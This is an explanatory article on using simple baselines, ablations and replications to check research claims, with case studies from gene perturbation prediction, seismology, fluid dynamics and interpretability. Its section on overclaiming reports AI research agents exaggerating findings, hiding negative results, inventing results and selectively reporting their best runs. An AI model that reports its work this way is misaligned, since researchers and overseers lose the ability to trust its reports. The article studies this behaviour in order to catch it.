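# Simple baselines as a safeguard when AI systems produce research findings

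## What baselines, ablations and replications test

A simple baseline is a deliberately plain method that researchers run on the same data as an elaborate one, to see whether the elaborate one adds anything. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have long judged new models this way, and the same check now applies to the work of AI research agents. An *AI research agent* is a language model with tools that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. Some of these agents write complete papers. Other checks on their work are repeated runs, held-out tests, ablations, tracing reported numbers to their source, and replication.

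Suppose an agent reports that its new method scores 84% at predicting from hospital records which patients will return within a month. The method may have found something in the records that nobody had noticed, but at least six other explanations fit the same score.

| Rival explanation | How it would produce the 84% | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The task is easy | 84 of every 100 patients stay away, so answering "no" every time scores 84% | Null model |
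| The run was lucky | The method usually scores about 80% | Repeated runs with different seeds |
| The answers leaked | The same patients appear in the training data and the test data | Held-out test |
| Extra computing did it | The agent tried 200 settings of the new method and one of the old | Baseline with the same budget |
| The new component is irrelevant | The agent also cleaned the data, and the cleaning raised the score | Ablation |
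| The number is wrong | The log of this run shows 81%; the 84% belongs to another run | Tracing the number to its run |

Strictly, a *baseline* is a reference method that a new method must beat on the same task for its claim to hold. A *null model* is a baseline that leaves out the effect the claim is about. Answering "no" for every patient is a null model because it ignores the records.

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights. A *seed* is the number that fixes those choices, and training again with other seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. A *held-out test* uses data that played no part in building or choosing the method. If the agent scored 200 versions on the test patients and kept the best, those patients no longer count as held out, even though no version trained on them. *Leakage* is when information about the test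 answers reaches a method before the test. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, compare it to teaching to the test and count about 650 affected papers across 30 disciplines.

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a method to see whether the result depends on it. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) describes a case where the starting point of a search mattered more than the language model running it. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that someone must fix before training starts. The language model seemed to find good ones in unusually few tries, but its search began from a sensible default configuration. When a classical search algorithm began from the same default, it caught up within a few evaluations and then pulled ahead. The language model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage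 points during tuning and nothing measurable on held-out data.

A *reproduction* reruns the same code on the same data. It can show that the code does not produce a reported 84%, but it will not expose leakage, because the same answers leak again. A *replication* tests the claim with a new implementation, new data or a different model. It can catch any of the six problems in the table, but a failed replication does not show which one caused the failure. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, it also does not necessarily mean that the original study was flawed.

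### The ladder of baselines

Baselines differ in how hard they are to beat. From the bottom up:

- *Constant or average prediction.* A model that forecasts electricity demand must beat a forecast of average demand every day.
- *Linear model.* This adds up the inputs with fixed weights; several deep learning models for predicting what altering a gene does to a cell failed to beat one.
- *Well-tuned earlier method.* A new training algorithm must beat the standard one after someone has tuned the standard one with equal care.
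- *Random search with the same budget.* An agent that refines programs over many rounds must beat a script that requests as many programs as the same money buys and keeps the best.

Tuning a baseline properly takes work, so people can easily skip it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Several papers had claimed that newer optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Many of those papers used a widely copied AdamW recipe with a poor learning rate. Correcting that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The newer optimizers did help,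 but much less than claimed, which is a common result when a method is compared with a good baseline.

A random search baseline has the same budget as the new method but leaves out the new idea. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared baselines of this kind with systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the better ones. Their simplest baseline asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. A second generated programs in batches, showing the model a random handful of earlier programs that had run without error. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each, the first baseline matched or beat an elaborate system called ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six. Because of cost, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a win on any single problem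 is weak evidence. However, at least one of the two baselines was competitive with the purpose-built systems in each of the four domains tested, which included mathematical problems and machine learning competitions.

### How a baseline changes the weight of a result

The reasoning behind all of this fits in one formula:

support for the claim ∝ P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result that is about equally likely either way has a ratio near 1 and gives almost no support to the claim, however impressive it looks. A baseline provides an estimate of the second probability, which readers would otherwise have to guess.

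Suppose this time that half the patients in the hospital test come back, so that predicting "no" for everyone scores only 50%. The claim is that the new method picks up something plainer methods miss. Before seeing the result, a reader gives the claim one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a method that really did this would reach 84% with probability 0.6. With only coin-flipping for comparison, the reader guesses that a score of 84% would be rare without the new idea and gives it a probability of 0.02. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. Multiplying the starting odds by 30 gives 7.5 to 1, so the reader now believes the claim with a probability of 88%.

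Then somebody trains and tests a linear model fifty times, each time on a fresh sample of patients, and it reaches 84% in twenty of the runs. The lower term of the ratio is now about 0.4, so the ratio is 1.5 and the probability that the claim is true is 27%, barely above where it started, even though the agent's score has not changed. If the linear model had fallen short of 84% in all fifty runs, the lower term would probably be below 0.06. The ratio would then be above 10 and the probability above 70%, and this time the probability would be based on a measurement.

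The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* defines likelihoodism as the view that statisticians should concern themselves only with ratios of this kind. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that these ratios are not enough. On Mayo's account, data support a hypothesis only if it passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were false. A ratio alone can fail to show whether the hypothesis passed such a test in two ways, both of which are relevant to baselines.

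One problem is selection. A ratio computed from the final data alone is the same whether the 84% came from the only run or the best of 200. The remedy is to include the number of attempts in the result. If the result is "the agent tried 200 versions and the best scored 84%", the denominator becomes the chance that the best of 200 useless versions scores at least 84%, which is much larger than the chance that a single useless version does.

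Mayo's other objection is that "claim false" covers many possibilities, and a comparison tests only the ones somebody names. In an example Mayo borrows, one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite likelihood ratio, yet it has hardly tested the 90% figure. Research agents make the same mistake with baselines. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that set out to show that a simple, interpretable model could forecast the load on heating and cooling systems better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model won by 22.4%, but the network had an R² of only 0.076, where 0 means no better than predicting the average and 1 means perfect. The agent itself noted that such networks typically score above 0.6. The 22.4% was calculated correctly, but the network had failed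 to train, so the comparison didn't show whether the simple model was any good. Repeating the last observed value as the forecast would have been a fairer baseline, and it takes one line of code.

### How an AI research agent works

Most research agents repeat some version of the same loop. They propose a change, run it, score it, and keep or discard it. When the loop ends, they write up the changes they kept. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) published a minimal version called autoresearch. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again. A person starts it in the evening and reads the log in the morning. An eight-hour run allows at most 96 experiments.

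Other teams have built on this design. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the agent may edit only one file and records every attempt in a table where the researchers have already entered the baseline scores. Its instructions forbid it to stop and ask whether to continue. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) must log each experiment's motive, exact change, computing budget and result, and it compares each result with the current best.

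More complete systems also choose the question and write the paper. The AI Scientist, an early one from 2024, did so for about $15 a paper, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed the literature, repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. People stepped in mainly for logistics, and engineering did not limit the agents' research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that their greatest weakness was experimental rigour.

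When an agent runs the loop hundreds of times, each decision to keep or discard an edit compares two noisy scores. Some edits therefore survive by luck, and the best score tends to overstate how good the method is. The loop also compares each edit only with the agent's own earlier work, so an agent that starts from a poor configuration can log dozens of improvements and still finish below a method that anyone could have downloaded. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira et al., 2026) used Karpathy's setup to compare language model agents with classical tuning algorithms, with equal computing resources for each. When both had to search the same fixed set of options, the classical algorithms consistently did better. Letting the agents rewrite the code freely narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with leading models of early 2026. A hybrid of the two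 approaches performed best.

Peer reviewers are not expected to read code, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, so coding errors are rarely found. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. About two-thirds came with an explanation of how the reported results were selected. This last figure is rough, because a second rater agreed with the first on selection for only six of ten systems.

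### Overclaiming and fraud

*Overclaiming* means stating a stronger conclusion than the experiments support, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish with a language model. None of the checks in the table depends on intent.

A more useful distinction is between invented results and real results that don't support the conclusion. Fei and colleagues had eight agent systems attempt 100 tasks drawn from published science, then used another AI agent to compare each report with the code and logs behind it. It found exaggerated findings or concealed negative results in 78.1% of the 800 runs. Invented results were rarer and depended heavily on the model, from 3 runs in 100 with Claude Opus 4.8 to 36 in 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. These rates are approximate. The judging agent agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but the researchers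 did not publish its accuracy for each type of failure. Still, the two problems need different checks. Looking for the run that produced a number will expose an invented one, but it won't catch an overclaim, because the run exists. A baseline, an ablation or a count of the attempts is needed to show that the conclusion does not follow.

Some of what the agents did is hard to call concealment, because they wrote the problems down. In 82.5% of runs, the agent noted a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but left its conclusion unchanged. The agent with the broken neural network called its headline finding "uninterpretable" in its review section but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

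Selective reporting comes closer to what people would call misconduct. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they recognised the practice. When the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not permit, most of the claimed improvement disappeared.

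## Scientific cases in which simple models matched deep learning

Weak or missing baselines misled human scientists before AI agents began to write papers. The fullest recent case comes from cell biology, where several teams have built large neural networks to predict how switching a gene on or off affects a cell. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven such networks with much simpler predictions, some of which a person could work out by hand, and found that none of the networks did better. Other researchers responded with good evidence that the comparison relied on faulty measures of success, and the debate continues.

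### The task and the seven models

A cell copies the genes it is using into RNA, and a sequencing machine can count those copies to measure how active each gene is. The list of these activity levels is an *expression profile*. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to one or more genes, usually made with the gene-editing system CRISPR, and it can change the activity of many other genes. The models are meant to predict the expression profile that follows a perturbation nobody has tried. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible gene pairs, so laboratories will never test more than a small share of them.

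Five of the seven networks were *foundation models*, which their developers had trained on profiles of millions of cells before anyone adapted them to a particular task. scGPT and scFoundation came with published claims that they could predict the effects of perturbations. The developers of the other three (scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) had built them for other uses, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added a linear output stage to each. The remaining two networks were GEARS, which uses a database of known gene functions, and CPA.

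The main data came from an earlier experiment on K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. The experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs, and measured the activity of 19,264 genes each time. Each model trained on all 100 single-gene results and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this five times with different random splits of the pairs.

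They set two baselines against the networks. The *no-change* baseline always predicts the profile of untreated cells, known as control cells. The *additive* baseline takes the effects of the two single perturbations and adds them up:

y_AB = y_A + y_B − y_control

Neither baseline uses the data on gene pairs. The values are logarithms, so adding two changes multiplies their effects. For example, a gene might have a base-2 log activity of 2 in control cells. Activating gene A raises it to 3, a doubling, and activating gene B raises it to 4, a quadrupling. The additive baseline predicts 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 when both are activated, eight times the control level. It subtracts 2 because the control level would otherwise count twice. The no-change baseline predicts 2.

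All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured error as the straight-line distance between the predicted and measured profiles, √Σ(ŷ_g − y_g)², over the 1,000 most active genes. The overall result was the same when they used a correlation measure or other selections of genes, including the genes that changed most.

### Predicting interactions between genes

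Two genes *interact* when changing both has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Biologists often test pairs of genes to find these interactions, but the additive rule cannot predict any of them because it always predicts the sum. A network could therefore have a higher average error than the additive rule and still be useful, if it could find the interactions.

For the gene in the example, where the additive prediction is 5, the possible outcomes look like this:

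| Measured with A and B both active | How it compares | Type of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Close enough to 5 to be noise | None |
| 3.5 | Between the control level of 2 and the additive 5 | Buffering |
| 7 | Well above 5 | Synergistic |
| 1 | Below the control level, though A and B each raise it | Opposite |

The 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes gave 124,000 possible interactions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 of these (about 4%) as interactions, and expected one in twenty of those to be false. They then counted a network as predicting an interaction wherever its prediction differed from the additive value by more than a threshold, and tried every possible threshold. None of the networks did better than the no-change baseline.

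A baseline that always predicts the control level can still find some interactions. In the example, it predicts 2 where the additive value is 5, which counts as strong buffering by this definition. It does the same wherever the two single effects have a large sum, and some of those cases do show buffering. The networks also mostly predicted buffering. They seldom predicted synergy, and were rarely right when they did.

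The raw predictions help to explain this. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one perturbation to another. Those of GEARS and scFoundation varied, but considerably less than the measurements.

### Predicting the effect of genes that nobody has perturbed

GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation also came with claims about a harder task, which is to predict the effect of a gene that never appears among the training perturbations. The additive rule has nothing to add up here, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two other baselines on three further datasets. One simply predicts the average profile over all the training perturbations. The other is a linear model:

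Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Here b is the average profile, G and P use ten numbers each to describe every measured gene and every perturbed gene, respectively, and W is a table of weights that links G and P. The model predicts the average profile plus a correction that depends on the perturbed gene. All four terms come from the training data through standard matrix algebra.

None of the networks in this test consistently beat either baseline. (The test left out CPA, which cannot do the task, and scFoundation, which needs genes that were missing from the data.) Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then ran a kind of ablation. They gave the linear model the internal descriptions of genes that scGPT and scFoundation had learned, and the descriptions of perturbations from GEARS. It did as well as or better than scGPT and GEARS with their own output stages. The most accurate approach was a linear model whose P came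 from a separate perturbation dataset. Training on other perturbation data had helped more than training on millions of ordinary cells, which had helped only a little.

The networks' developers had compared them with baselines that were easy to beat. For single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2024) used a no-change baseline, a linear model that spreads effects along an inferred gene network, and CPA, which was not designed for unseen genes. The linear model in scGPT's evaluation appears to predict no change for any gene it has not seen.

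Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to be fair to the networks. They asked the developers to check their code, and when the CPA team sent a correction that made CPA worse, they reported the original version. They tested only four datasets. They also mostly used default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days, so more tuning might improve some of the networks. A separate team at Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), also found a simple baseline that beat the leading deep learning methods, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

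### The reply: some measures favour the average

If predicting the average beats a sophisticated network, either the network has learned little or the measure of success is poor. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argued for the second explanation in *Diversity by Design*, a response to an early version of the Ahlmann-Eltze study and several benchmarks with similar conclusions. They traced the average's success to two faults in common measures.

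One fault is that important errors are diluted. Most genes hardly respond to any given perturbation, so the average profile is nearly right for most genes and wrong only for the few that matter. Mejia and colleagues took the average profile and corrected its values for the 25 most distinctive genes of each perturbation, about 0.3% of the total. This made a useless prediction valuable, but mean squared error, which counts every gene equally, improved much less than a measure that gives those genes more weight.

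The other fault affects measures that compare predicted and measured changes from control cells. If almost every perturbation puts cells under stress, perturbed cells will share many differences from control cells. The average captures these shared differences and so gets a high correlation, though it contains no information about any particular gene. When Mejia and colleagues enlarged or shrank the shared difference in two real datasets, the average's score rose and fell with it.

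Mejia and colleagues used laboratory-style controls to show that a measure, rather than the networks, is at fault. A chemist who tests water for lead also tests a sample known to contain no lead (a *negative control*) and one known to contain some (a *positive control*). If the two results do not differ, the result for the real sample means nothing. For a measure of prediction, the average is a good negative control because it is the same whichever gene was perturbed. The positive control should be about as good as any prediction could be. To make one, they randomly split the cells that had received the same perturbation into two halves and used one half to predict the other. They call this a *technical duplicate*, and it stands in for a repeat of the experiment.

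In one of the two datasets, the duplicate, an actual measurement of the right answer, had a higher mean squared error than the average and the control profile, neither of which depended on which perturbation was applied. The duplicate contained only 32 cells per perturbation, so its values were noisy, whereas the other two pooled many more cells. Mean squared error penalised the noise in thousands of irrelevant genes and gave little weight to the signal in the important ones. A network that scores no better than the average on such a measure may therefore still have learned a great deal, which is a hard objection to answer.

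Their alternative is a weighted error:

WMSE = Σ w_i (μ_i − μ̂_i)²

Here μ_i is the measured level of gene i and μ̂_i is the predicted level. The weights w_i add up to 1 and are largest for genes that respond differently to this perturbation than to the others. With these weights, the duplicate scored best.

The same fault can also damage a network during training. A network trained to reduce mean squared error learns that it can keep the error low by predicting the average, which could explain the nearly constant predictions that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had found. Mejia and colleagues retrained GEARS to reduce the weighted error instead. Its median weighted R² on pairs of genes rose from −0.068 to 0.555, compared with slightly below 0 for predicting the average. Its score on an unweighted correlation also improved, so the gain was not limited to the weighted measure. *Needles in the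 Haystack*, a later conference paper that makes the same diagnosis, reports that training on a measure of this kind improved several families of models.

The gains were smaller for unseen genes. There, the retrained GEARS overtook the average when the researchers looked only at the 5% of perturbations with the most responding genes. For pairs, the researchers compared GEARS with the average, the control profile and the duplicate, but not with the additive rule, the baseline that had beaten it.

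### Calibrating a measure with controls

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, extended this work to 14 datasets and 13 measures. They call a measure *well calibrated* if it clearly separates the positive control from the negative one. They introduced a new positive control, the *interpolated duplicate*, which pulls a duplicate's noisy values towards steadier ones so that the duplicate doesn't score poorly merely because it contains few cells.

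They also expressed calibration as a number, the *dynamic range fraction*. To illustrate the idea with invented figures, suppose a perfect prediction has an error of 0, the average has an error of 10, and the positive control has an error of 4. The controls are then 6 points apart, or 60% of the distance from the average to perfection, which leaves room for a network that has learned something to score visibly better than the average. If the positive control has an error of 9.8, the gap is only 2% of that distance, and a good network will look much like a useless one. If its error is 11, the measure wrongly ranks the positive control as worse than the average.

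Mean squared error and the correlation of changes from control cells were often poorly calibrated across the 14 datasets. Weighted measures and measures that rank predictions against each other were consistently better calibrated. On the well-calibrated measures, deep learning models beat the average, the control profile and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive rule on pairs.

Researchers can calibrate a measure without a deep learning model, choosing it from the controls alone before they know which model it will favour. The people who did this work have a stake in the outcome. Mejia and Miller work for Shift Bioscience, which announced the result as support for using such models to look for drug targets, and Bo Wang, a co-author of the earlier paper, helped to create scGPT. These interests are a reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis, but they do not explain why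 a duplicate comes last.

### Differences shared by all perturbed cells

*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak et al., 2025), a *Nature Biotechnology* study from EPFL in Lausanne, tested the deep learning models CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. When the task was to predict the effects of perturbing single genes not seen in training, a baseline that always predicted the average perturbed cell beat all three models on every dataset, as measured by the usual correlation between predicted and actual changes from control cells.

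In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells but only 25% of control cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA. Many perturbations damage chromosomes, and cells of this type respond by halting their division. A network that predicts halted division for every perturbation will therefore be right quite often without having learned anything about individual genes.

To measure the shared difference, they drew an arrow from the average control cell to the average cell for each perturbation, and compared its direction with that of an arrow from the same starting point to the average of all perturbed cells. A similarity of 1 means the two arrows point the same way, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The mean similarity was 0.76 in one widely used dataset and 0.50 in the data on gene pairs that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used. Across the ten datasets, the networks tended to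 score higher where the mean similarity was higher, with a correlation of 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

The proposed correction is to measure every change from the average perturbed cell instead of the average control cell:

Δ_X = y_X − y_average perturbed

This correction removes what the perturbations share. After it, all the methods scored poorly on unseen genes, with scGPT slightly ahead. A second test checked whether a prediction was closer to the measured profile of the right perturbation than to those of other perturbations. The networks barely improved on the average in this test.

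There was some sign of real learning when the researchers used the predictions to separate perturbations that make chromosomes unstable from those that do not. They scored this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Fine-tuned scGPT reached 0.73, and no other method was much better than chance.

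Systema and the work by Miller and colleagues agree that one measure was faulty but reached different results after replacing it. Miller and colleagues found that the networks performed better than they had appeared to, while Systema, by Viñas Torné and colleagues, found that they performed worse than their published scores suggested, though a little better than the average. Both can be true, since a network can beat an uninformative baseline and still predict poorly.

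### Majority vote and curated data

Some researchers pose an easier yes-or-no question, whether gene X responds to perturbation Y. A simple baseline can do surprisingly well here too. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, a workshop paper by Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026), tested a majority vote, which predicts each measured gene's most common answer in the training data regardless of which gene was perturbed. It was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, which include only selected cases, but its performance collapsed on the full, unfiltered data from the same kind of experiment.

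*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) helps to explain how simple models can match deep learning. When a benchmark pools all combinations of genes and perturbations, the score can depend mainly on how often each gene responds. Suppose some genes in a benchmark respond to nine in ten perturbations and the rest respond to one in ten. A baseline that always predicts each gene's majority outcome, "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second, is 90% accurate. The remedy is to score each gene separately on how well a model distinguishes the perturbations that affect it from those that don't. The baseline cannot do better than chance on this test because it gives the same answer for every perturbation of a gene.

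The baseline revealed a problem with the data more than with any particular model. Most of a 75% score on the curated benchmark was available without reasoning about biology, so a language model with that score might appear to have reasoned when it had not. On the unfiltered data, Sun and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answer from the most similar known genes, matched methods that use large language models.

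### What each side has established

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues showed that the published networks did not beat very simple predictions on the measures the field was using. Their result on pairs of genes has held up better than their result on unseen genes. A measure that favours the average can explain why the average beat a network on unseen genes, but the additive rule makes a different prediction for every pair from noisy measurements, so such a measure should put it at a disadvantage. The rule still beat the networks, including on the genes that changed most, where dilution is less of a problem. Miller and colleagues themselves report that deep learning beat the additive rule only in some cases.

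Defenders of the networks have shown that a tie with the average is weak evidence against a network when the measure doesn't give even a repeat of the experiment a good score. Such a tie is about as probable for a network that has learned a good deal as for one that has learned nothing. Benchmarks that relied on these measures alone therefore don't support the conclusion that the networks were useless.

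The replacement measures also have problems. Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, points out that researchers who use "the other perturbations" as a reference must specify which ones. Including the test perturbations leaks information about the answers. Using only the training perturbations makes the score depend on how the data were split, so results from different splits are hard to compare. Palla also objects that a drug researcher wants to know what a perturbation will do, which is a separate question from how it differs from other perturbations.

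*Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025) found that a popular ranking measure changes a great deal with the choice of distance metric and the overall size of the predicted effects. The Arc Institute used a version of that measure in its public contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge. According to Lapierre in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, some leading competitors called their entries "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion".

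In a recent benchmark, *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of fault, in the evaluation software. The code often copies a network's single predicted profile once for each real cell, then runs a statistical test that treats the copies as separate cells in perfect agreement. A tiny predicted change can therefore count as significant. Under the assumptions of their analysis, testing 100 copies against 100 control cells multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding any information. In practice, 67.1% of 620.9 million combinations passed as significant. This affected comparisons of precision, the share of a model's predicted responding genes that really responded. When the researchers increased the number of genes checked from 50 to the maximum, the most precise model changed in 86.7% of evaluations.

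In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a talk given after the replies had appeared, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) listed a drawback for every measure in use, including their own. Plain error is sensitive to outliers. Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell leaves it unclear what a good baseline would be. Scoring only the genes that respond excludes every case in which the right answer is "no change".

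Larger datasets may do more than better measures to settle whether deep learning outperforms simple models. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested over 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They too saw little benefit from foundation models on the gene-pair data used in earlier studies. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some models, but not all, clearly beat the baselines. In K562 cells, the best model closed 77% of the gap between the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error. They measured this with plain distance, the kind of measure that critics had blamed, so such a measure can detect a good model when there are enough data.

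Performance depended mainly on the information about genes used as input. The ten best sources were all forms of existing knowledge, such as maps of which proteins interact and written descriptions of what genes do. The method that turned this information into predictions was a simple average over the most similar known genes, and diffusion models and other elaborate alternatives did not beat it. The result did not favor GenBio AI, the company behind the study, since none of its own AIDO models reached the top ten. Panagopoulos and colleagues reached a compatible result. Their best method overall was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, using a public database of gene functions. It did better than both the linear models and the deep networks, although none of the methods had been tuned.

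The dispute has changed what researchers report. *MRFlow* (2026), which presents a new deep learning model, includes the average and a simple regression among its baselines because of these studies, though it gives no confidence intervals across seeds. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) reports that a linear model reached a correlation of 0.515 on a new cell line, compared with 0.460 for the proposed deep learning model. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models are better overall.

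### Aftershocks and fluid equations

Seismologists had a similar but shorter debate some years earlier. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues published a neural network in *Nature* that predicted where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake. They trained it on more than 131,000 pairs of earthquakes and aftershocks, and it reached an AUC of 0.849 on separate test data. The classic method, which calculates how an earthquake changes the stress on nearby faults, reached 0.583. The gap suggested that the network had learned something about the physics that seismologists had missed.

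The network had 13,451 adjustable parameters. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed, also in *Nature*, that a logistic regression with two parameters did just as well. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, which is what a single artificial neuron does. The network's score was genuine and beat the classic method's, but that method, though established, was only slightly better than guessing on this test, so beating it was not evidence that the problem needed deep learning.

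In fluid dynamics, engineers predict how air and water move by solving partial differential equations on a computer. This can be slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 studies that claimed to have beaten a standard numerical method on such equations and found that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

The weakness usually lay in how the researchers compared speeds. Any numerical solver runs faster but less accurately on a coarser grid. If a network gives a rough answer in one second and a solver gives a very precise one in a hundred, the network looks a hundred times as fast, but the solver might also give a rough answer in one second. A fair comparison holds either accuracy or running time equal and uses a solver that specialists would choose for that equation. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that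 researchers were leaving negative results unpublished, which makes a field look more successful than it is even when each published comparison is sound.

### What the cases share, and a case where deep learning won

Researchers in each of these fields had compared their networks with a respectable baseline that was easy to beat, and reviewers had accepted it. A better baseline took little work to run in each case, but the people who ran it usually had no stake in the network. Researchers also learned about the problem from these baselines. The average did well on gene perturbations partly because perturbed cells resemble each other, and that resemblance led Viñas Torné and colleagues to the cells that had stopped dividing.

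Simple models do not always match deep learning, and protein structure prediction is a clear example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods of predicting that shape in a contest called CASP. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and each group predicts them without seeing the answers, using whatever method it thinks best. Developers cannot choose a weak opponent or run a rival's method with poor settings, because the rivals run their own methods.

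In the 2020 CASP contest, DeepMind's deep learning system AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. As Palla notes, CASP also sorts its proteins by difficulty. The easy ones are similar to a protein whose structure is known, so copying that structure is already a good baseline. On the hardest group, which has no such templates, AlphaFold 2 still had a median score of 87 out of 100 on the contest's main measure, which copying could not have produced.

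## Simple baselines in interpretability and alignment research

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, have also seen promising results shrink once someone ran a simple baseline. Most examples come from *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network. One aim of interpretability is to detect from a model's internal activity when it is deceiving its users or helping with something harmful. AI agents that do alignment research use this field's methods and benchmarks, so they inherit any weaknesses in its comparisons.

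### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens. At each layer it turns every token into a list of a few thousand numbers, the token's *activations*. A *linear probe* is a logistic regression on these numbers. To make one that detects harmful requests, a researcher collects requests labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations x for each, and fits a weight for every number:

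p(harmful) = σ(w·x + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. A probe takes little compute to train and run, but someone has to decide in advance what to look for and supply the labels.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small separate network that rewrites the activations as a longer list z, then tries to rebuild them from it:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

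The list often has tens of thousands of entries, called *latents*, but at most a few hundred are active for any one token. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping the number of active latents small. Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers by letting the concepts overlap, but if the SAE must rebuild each token's x from a few latents, each latent may come to stand for one concept, such as legal terminology. Another language model then reads the passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of it.

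Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE against the right answers. They mostly judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how well the SAEs reconstructed the model's activations.

### A test on 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether SAEs improve a job that researchers already do with probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers applied directly to the activations. Most of the tests used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

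Kantamneni and colleagues measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing on the test data would have favoured SAEs, because with so many to try, some would score well by luck. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

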